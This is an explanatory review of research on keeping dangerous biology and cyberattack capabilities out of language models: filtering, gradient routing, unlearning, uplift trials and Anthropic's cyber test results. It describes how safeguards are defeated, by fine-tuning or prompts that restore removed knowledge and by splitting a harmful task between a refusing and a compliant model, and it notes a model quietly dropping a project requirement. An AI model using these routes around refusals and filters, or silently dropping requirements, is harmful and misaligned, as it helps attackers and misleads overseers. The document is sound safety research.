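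Biology is harder to remove than Spanish, because it shares much of its vocabulary with medicine and chemistry, while Spanish has many words that English doesn't. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove it in their next experiment, training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, and it removed more biology than either filter. But it needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

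They then retrained each model on biology until it matched one that had seen everything.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering, and both lasted roughly seven times as long as RMU.

Experiments on models this small can show whether training can steer a subject into particular weights and which method does it best under equal conditions, but not whether the same method would stop a capable model from helping with a weapon. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so they measured how badly the models predicted biology text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than hazardous material would.

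### How GRAM sends a subject to its own module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which isolates several subjects at once. A *gradient* is a calculation of how to change each weight to improve the model's next prediction. GRAM controls which weights receive the gradients from each piece of text.

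Each layer of the network has a large core block, which handles general knowledge, and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training then works as follows:

1. The developer sorts the training text into general text and sensitive subjects, such as virology.
2. When the model reads general text, the core runs and receives the gradients. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules switched on.
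3. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module run together. The virology module always receives the gradients, but the core receives them only half the time.
4. The other modules stay off while the model reads virology, so they learn nothing from it.

The output of a layer is the sum of the parts that are on:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is either 1 or 0. Setting the virology module's m to 0 removes that module's contribution, along with whatever the model learned only there. The core keeps some knowledge of virology because it received half of the gradients. If it received none, the separation would be cleaner, but the complete model would be worse at virology.

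One training run can serve many kinds of user. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate run for each. A company could also delete the modules before releasing the weights, but anyone who stole the complete model would get the modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure success with a *compute ratio*. They first train an ordinary model on all the text and record its prediction error at each step. For any other model, on any subject,

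compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's error) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's full training)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, its ratio is 0.6. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for the others.

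Measured ratios on removed subjects are well above 0, because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject. In a preliminary test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one removed category and filtering scored 0.65, while both scored 0.99 on a category they had kept. A ratio of 0.6 in virology doesn't mean the model has 60% of a virologist's knowledge or is 60% as dangerous.

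The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Averaged over five combinations of subjects, GRAM nearly matched separately filtered models in both the abilities it kept and those it removed. Virology ability stayed high whether the virology module ran alone or with all the others. An alternative that needs less compute is to train a model on general text and then add a small adapter for each subject. This did about as well with one adapter but worse with several.

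GRAM and filtering differed most when Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM therefore looks considerably safer when labels are poor, although filtering is the better-tested method when they are good.

Roland and colleagues also tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens. This reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. The attack was mild, using about one six-hundredth as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe their attack as a model of a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the capability.

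### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on removed subjects but stayed near the ordinary model's on general text. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, so removing a subject makes little difference. In a larger model, they suggest, more of the improvement on virology text comes from virology itself, so a model that never saw the subject misses that improvement.

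The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the attack used the same 0.5 million tokens at every size, although larger models had been trained on much more text. If the proportions of the main experiment hold at every size, the smallest model was trained on about 2.5 million tokens on each subject and the largest on about 250 million. The attack would then equal 20% of the original material for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues say that they expected an improvement for this reason.

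They also ran each of the two largest model sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's result on the virology it was supposed to keep departed from the trend, and they attribute this to poorly chosen settings.

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of a leading system. Developers also usually fine-tune a model heavily after pretraining to make it follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. They expect that using GRAM in a commercial system would take significant engineering effort, which developers may prefer to avoid.

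According to *Deep Ignorance*, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by mid-2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. EleutherAI blames competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data. As a result, almost all the evidence that outsiders can check comes from models far weaker than the ones that cause the most concern.

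### Giving each user only what they need

Even if filtering works, a vetted biologist and an anonymous user may need different models. The computer security principle of *least privilege* gives each user only the access that a task requires. GRAM could provide this kind of access if the developer planned for it before training. Other researchers have tried to add it to finished models.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, do this by limiting how much of each weight matrix the model may use. They rewrite a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order:

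W(g) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece g

The number g is the privilege level. If there are 100 pieces and g is 40, the last 60 contribute nothing. The researchers fine-tune the model at full privilege and at randomly chosen lower levels, so that it still works when some pieces are missing. A separate program can then choose a level for each request.

Lowering g everywhere makes the model worse at hard problems first. In a bracket-matching test, a one-billion-parameter model still solved easy cases at moderate levels of g but failed on harder ones. To target particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues lowered g only in selected layers. In a half-billion-parameter model, they found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, while preserving performance in the other subjects they tested.

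The full capability remains in the weights because the developer needs to be able to restore it. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompting or fine-tuning may recover it, so their method suits only hosted services.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) develop this into a system with a separate profile for each user in *Capability-Gated Language Models*. They divided a 1.7-billion-parameter model into 84 adjustable parts with ten levels each, which gives 10⁸⁴ possible settings. They then searched for settings that lowered WMDP scores without much damage elsewhere.

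They chose the settings using half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the method worked much less well. In biology and chemistry, suppression fell by at least half. In cybersecurity it disappeared, and the model did slightly better than with no restriction. No cybersecurity setting met their limit on damage to ordinary text prediction.

Vanagas and colleagues also tested what happens when one user has two restrictions. On the new questions, adding a second restriction usually preserved or strengthened the first. Usefulness was less predictable, because small losses that are harmless separately can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a model favours the right answer to a history question by 3 points, and each restriction takes away 2. Either restriction alone leaves the right answer ahead by 1 point, but both together put it behind by 1. In one test, the model answered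 92 questions correctly under each restriction separately, but got 3 of them wrong under both.

Two users can also pool their answers. If one has access to biology and the other to chemistry, together they have both. A user who is denied a subject may be able to get it through another customer's account, so the system can deny a subject to a group only by denying it to every member.

### Facts and skills

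Filtering seems to work best on knowledge that appears in few documents. For example, a model can't easily infer which mutation helped a virus spread between animals, and the answer is likely to appear only in specialised papers. Removing those papers from the training data keeps the model from learning the fact, unless it can be inferred from the remaining data.

Filtering training data may affect a model's tendencies differently from its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* cites two research teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Those teams suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien, Casper and their colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on precise information.

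Skills built from general reasoning are probably closer to tendencies in this respect. GRAM's cybersecurity module, for example, learned from research papers on cybersecurity, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code. Switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting the papers, but presumably leaves much of its ability to read a program and notice a mistake, which is also how people find security flaws. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

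*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes the same problem in terms of what a filter removes. An ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that improve a dangerous capability, but a real filter removes tokens on related subjects, because those are what people can label. These two sets of tokens overlap a good deal in virology but much less in planning or persuasion. A model can learn planning or persuasion from novels, emails, business reports and almost anything else people write, so filtering out every example of planning would leave very little text.

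Filtering may also weaken where it now works, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. The same paper raises the possibility that filtering becomes more effective with model size up to a point and then less effective.

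## Experiments in which the missing ingredient comes from outside

Filtering training data controls what a model learns during training, but the model can also use information it receives later. A user can paste a passage into the prompt, the model can fetch one from the web, or another model can write one. The user's knowledge and skill matter too, and the user may lack something that no text can supply.

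### Knowledge in the prompt

Language models can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that it makes unlearning an incomplete way to stop a model from doing something. By "ununlearning" they mean using the prompt to supply knowledge that a developer removed or that the model never had. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X a request that depends on the missing knowledge, ununlearning succeeds when

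M̂(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

They illustrate this with a model that builds its concepts out of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, and the developer can't remove stripes without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user can therefore reintroduce the concept of a tiger by asking about a big striped cat.

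At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw a tiger in training, and the same description works on that model too. The argument therefore applies equally to data filtering.

The argument is conceptual, without measurements, and the tiger example makes ununlearning look easier than it often would be. The user has to know what a tiger is to describe one. Three words are enough to describe a tiger, but a difficult laboratory method might take many pages, and someone who can write those pages needs less help from the model. Ununlearning is most useful to people who have the missing information, or know where to find it, and want the model to do something with it.

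Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because a harmless fact can complete a dangerous inference and it isn't always obvious which facts will. A refusal can also help an attacker by revealing which chemical recipes are worth pursuing.

### An open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* tested this on its filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 hazardous biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The models took the test both "closed-book", without the abstracts, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

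Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version. Even long fine-tuning had restored only part of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but when given an abstract of perhaps a few hundred words, they could answer a question about it.

The researchers chose questions that anyone could answer from the abstract, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a workable plan. Specialised papers require a lot of background knowledge, and a model without it would presumably make more mistakes with them.

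Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But none of the defences worked once the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking may therefore help on a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, though it gives open-weight models little protection.

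A hosted service could also take advantage of the filtered models' ability to use information they weren't trained on. The researchers suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. This would give a vaccine researcher access to the expert literature without another training run.

### Models that can search the web

When a model can search the web, the user no longer has to find the missing passage, so filtering gives little protection when the missing fact is easy to look up.

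In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* plays down this problem. It argues that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model would offer limited *uplift* (improvement over what the person could do with existing tools such as the internet). Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, had changed his mind by autumn 2026. He warned that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He thought he had reasoned too much from the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, for example, but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night.

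The footnote's argument works if the model only finds a document and gives it to the user. But a model that can also apply the document to the user's problem, correct mistakes and keep working for days supplies skill and labour that a search engine doesn't, so the argument fails in that case.

### Inferring a city from its distances

A model may be able to work out the missing fact even if nobody supplies it, as in Soares's example of the round Earth. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models do this during training, when the evidence is scattered over many documents.

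In one experiment, the researchers gave five cities, including Paris, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction of each labelled city from known ones, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third normally determines which is correct. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't guess from a near neighbour.

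After training the model, the researchers asked it which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the model consistently gave the right answers more often when asked about City 50337 than when asked about the wrong label.

Other models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, or the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. A single flip is almost no evidence of a coin's bias, which shows up only in the average of a hundred or more flips. A filter that examines documents one at a time would have no reason to remove any of them.

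The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two, which suggests that the ability improves with general capability. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked worse than training on thousands, and essentially failed on three tasks. But the researchers didn't let the models reason in writing about those examples, which today's models usually do.

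This is good evidence that models can connect scattered hints but weaker evidence that they can rebuild a deleted subject. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to match a label to it. A model trained on filtered data may have learned nothing comparable about the deleted subject. The training set also had about 5,000 examples for each city, all on the same narrow task, whereas a filter is likely to leave fewer and messier traces.

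Later work has found similar inferences in other settings. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from earlier training to make sense of later data. These experiments make it more likely that the ability is general, but they don't test whether a strong model can reconstruct hazardous science from the harmless science around it.

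How a model infers a fact also affects whether people can notice that it has done so. If it works the fact out in writing, overseers can read its reasoning. The models in *Connecting the Dots* learned the fact during training and used it without writing down how they knew it.

### Two models on one task

A third possible source is another model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to two models. One is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other is weaker but complies with any request. Harmful tasks often require both capability and compliance.

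When the attacker split tasks between the two models, they succeeded much more often than either model did alone. In one test, the attacker wanted code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded 3% alone. With two independent attempts at 3% each, at least one would succeed less than 6% of the time, so a second try doesn't explain the gain.

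The tasks were small, such as writing flawed code or manipulative tweets, and the models are now old. The result still exposes a gap in how developers test for safety. A developer who tests each model separately will find that the capable one refuses and the weak one fails. Both findings are correct, but they reveal little about what someone could do with the two models together.

The same applies to suppressed knowledge, because a filtered model can read what an unfiltered one writes. *Deep Ignorance* estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that holds, an attacker who lacks some knowledge today may only have to wait about a year for a model that can supply it.

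General-purpose models can also work with specialised ones. Biologists use AI tools to predict or design proteins and other molecules, and operating these tools normally takes expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents can manage the initial interactions with such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. Getting a tool to run falls far short of designing something that works, and the paper recommends testing the agents' design ability directly.

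In some cases the general model may not need the specialised tool. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, the model did better than a straightforward application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. Withholding ESM-2 would therefore not have stopped the model from making useful predictions of this kind.

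### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models were answering difficult biology questions better than most specialists. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This showed that models could supply a lot of knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use it.

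Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomized trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

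The participants then worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was a harmless one common in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

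The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two specified rings of DNA called *plasmids*, and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main measure. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons and excluded people who dropped out. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

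So few people finished the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

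Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why such knowledgeable models helped so little. The first is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. The second is that beginners may be bad at getting help from a model, since they don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

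The cell growth results don't fit the first explanation very well. The researchers expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one. Far more people failed at assembling the DNA and at producing the virus.

### Where the attempts failed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices depend on analysing sequences, which needs no manual skill.

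The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having asked for the right ones. Many of them asked for several fragments, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The table covers all 77 people in the AI group and is based on what each person did in their last attempt.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the AI group | 77 | – |
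| Asked for materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Produced the correct plasmids | 12 | 41% |

The notebooks show that nearly half of the 56 people with the right materials were working from a plan that couldn't have succeeded, often after bad advice from a model. Bench work had looked like the main obstacle in the original figures because only 12 of those 56 succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 people the right plan and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have made the plasmids, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

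The trial still supports the point that knowledge isn't enough to complete a route when practical skill is scarce. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed at the lab work, and the route had further steps after that. But the models were a less reliable source of knowledge than their test scores had suggested, so part of what participants lacked was knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They think a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

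Tasks that people can do entirely on a computer give a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks with an expert comparison, novices with AI also did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

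The Massachusetts trial also provides little evidence about people who already have the practical skill. A trained technician without specialist knowledge of viruses would have got past many of the problems that stopped the novices. Suppressing a model's knowledge matters most for such people, because knowledge may be the only thing they lack. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting pilot studies of experts now, because studies of experts will be harder to design. It adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

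A large effect on novices wouldn't increase the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that an attacker also needs materials and a motive, and that many possible outbreaks wouldn't involve novices.

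### Finding the scarce ingredient

The most direct way to find out which ingredient is scarce is to supply one and measure how much the success rate rises. Suppose a project needs both a good plan and good bench work, and that 30% of attempts have a good plan and 40%, independently, have good bench work. Then 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, succeed. Supplying a good plan to every attempt raises the success rate to 40%, while supplying good bench work raises it to 30%. The plan is the scarcer ingredient, but 60% of attempts still fail when all of them have one.

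The same method works on AI systems. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. The researchers marked each answer against about 20 criteria based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so they lacked the judgement to see which part of it mattered.

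*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests on laboratory procedures. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best. A developer who deleted facts from such a model would be suppressing something it has plenty of. The model's poor judgement might already limit an attacker, though that limit could disappear in the next model.

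Tests of separate skills can also miss a weakness that appears only in a complete project. On its automated biology tests, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 about as good as the larger Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. It then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 for a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two tries. In one it delivered 17 and dropped the requirement to avoid the second target, and in the other it delivered nothing. It kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure how large the difference between the models is.

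### When a model replaces an expert

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of these weapons. In practice, the model would have to enable a well-funded team to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 doesn't cross this threshold, but treats it as crossing the lower one, which covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons.

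The higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such teams. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and says its past arguments would support the same conclusions under either wording.

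The new wording rightly identifies the scarce ingredient and focuses on whether the model can replace it. But a model can raise the risk a lot without replacing a specialist. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success without a specialist and a 20% chance with one. A model that raises the team's chance from 2% to 10% is still a poor replacement, but it makes success five times as likely. It can also help any number of teams at once, while a specialist can join only one at a time.

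It is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. Trials take months, which is now longer than the time between model releases. GovAI therefore suggests running trials on a schedule separate from releases, ideally every six months, and developing safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

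## A deployed case: models not trained for cyberattack

A computer can check within hours whether an attack on software works, so cybersecurity tests keep up with new models better than laboratory trials do. They also provide the best public record of suppression in commercial models. In 2026 Anthropic suppressed cyberattack skill in several models it sold to the public, and published test results as it did so.

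### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Later models combined different ways of limiting the same skill.

| Release | Model | How Anthropic limited cyberattack |
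|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | tried to reduce the skill during training, added classifiers |
| by early June | Opus 4.8 | avoided training on cyber tasks, added classifiers |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | kept the skill, added much stricter classifiers |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | kept the skill, restricted access to vetted users |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | avoided training on cyber tasks, added classifiers |

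Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7, its new public model, was weaker than its unreleased model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic treated Opus 4.7 as a trial, writing that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means weakening them while leaving other skills alone. Outsiders can't tell how well this worked because they have no copy of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

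*Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that Anthropic intentionally avoided training the next two Opus models on cyber tasks. Anthropic describes leaving out deliberate practice, which is a milder measure than filtering everything about security out of the text the model reads. A model still learns a good deal about how programs break when it learns to debug ordinary ones.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single model under two names. Fable 5 has classifiers that block most cybersecurity work, and Anthropic sells it to anyone. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts some of those blocks and restricts who can use the model.

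### What each test asks for

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could abuse, and an *exploit* is code that abuses it. Finding a vulnerability may involve no more than making the program crash in a revealing way. A full exploit takes control of the program, which is usually much harder. Anthropic used four main tests:

- **OSS-Fuzz** gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. A crash that corrupts memory earns 0.2, and taking over the program's flow of control earns the maximum of 1.0.
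- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. Anthropic made ten attempts at each, half of them with prompts to keep trying if the model stopped early.
- **Firefox 147** starts from 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets five attempts per group, against a version without some of the browser's usual defences.
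- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, asks for a whole operation instead of a single exploit. The model works through several dependent stages in a simulated network that includes monitoring software and imitation employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap in scores between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus model closed. On Firefox, for example, the newer model closed (52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8), or 55%, of the gap.

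| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In its document on Mythos 5, Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 61.5% on OSS-Fuzz. This is almost certainly an error, because Anthropic had earlier reported 61.5% as the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 scored zero.

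### A gap that remained and a gap that closed

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 did, but it was clearly worse at turning them into attacks. The Firefox results separate the two skills well because they also count partial successes. Opus 4.8 made at least some progress in 172 of its 250 attempts and turned 13% of those into full exploits. Opus 5 made progress in 218 and turned 60% of those into full exploits, while Mythos 5 made progress in 225 and did so in 98%. Nearly all the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore in how often they turned partial progress into a full exploit.

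It is encouraging for suppression that a company sold a model that was excellent at general programming but noticeably less dangerous in one respect than the company's best model.

Discouragingly, the public models soon improved. On the same Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced 3 working exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 22 and Opus 5 produced 131. All three models were released within fifteen weeks, even though Anthropic tried to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7 and avoided cyber training in the other two. Anthropic attributes the skill of Opus 5 to general improvement. Progress was less regular on other tests, and Opus 4.8 did no better than Opus 4.7 on OSS-Fuzz.

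Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, but within about three months it matched part of the capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points per attempt for the stages of an exploit, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 with prompts to keep trying. Opus 5 also had some success on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets, at 79.4% against 76.7%. Mythos Preview was still ahead on complete exploits, with 12 against 4 on OSS-Fuzz and 70.8% against 52.4% on Firefox.

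### Did leaving out the training cause the gap?

The tests can't show that withholding training caused the difference in exploits, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models. A proper experiment would compare two copies of Opus 5, one with cyber training and one without, but no such pair is available. Anthropic also keeps the details of its training private, so outsiders don't know how much practice at cyberattack Mythos 5 had.

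Another explanation is that Mythos 5 is better at long tasks. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model's lead over Anthropic's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. Building an exploit takes many more steps than causing a crash, so Opus 5 might have fallen behind at that stage even with identical training. In biology, Opus 5 likewise kept up with Mythos 5 on short tests but failed to finish the 24-hour protein project.

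But Opus 5 isn't weak at demanding programming in general. It scored higher than every other model, including Fable 5, on a coding test called Frontier-Bench. If long tasks were its only problem, we would expect it to struggle there too. The missing practice and the difference between the models probably both contributed, but the published results don't show how much each did.

The evidence that general progress raises cyberattack skill is firmer, because it comes from successive models under much the same policy. But Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic text from other models, which it doesn't identify. If any of those models were good at cyberattack, the text may have passed some of their skill to Opus 5 without anyone intending it.

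All the scores in the table come from tests with safeguards off. They measure what the models could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the classifiers, rather than what an ordinary customer can get Opus 5 to do.

### Attacks that don't need a new exploit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much smaller gap. It gave early versions of the models simulated computer networks to attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. In one of these, a company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the institute judged the two models similarly capable.

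A second network, "Doing Life", adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Both models failed in a simulated industrial plant.

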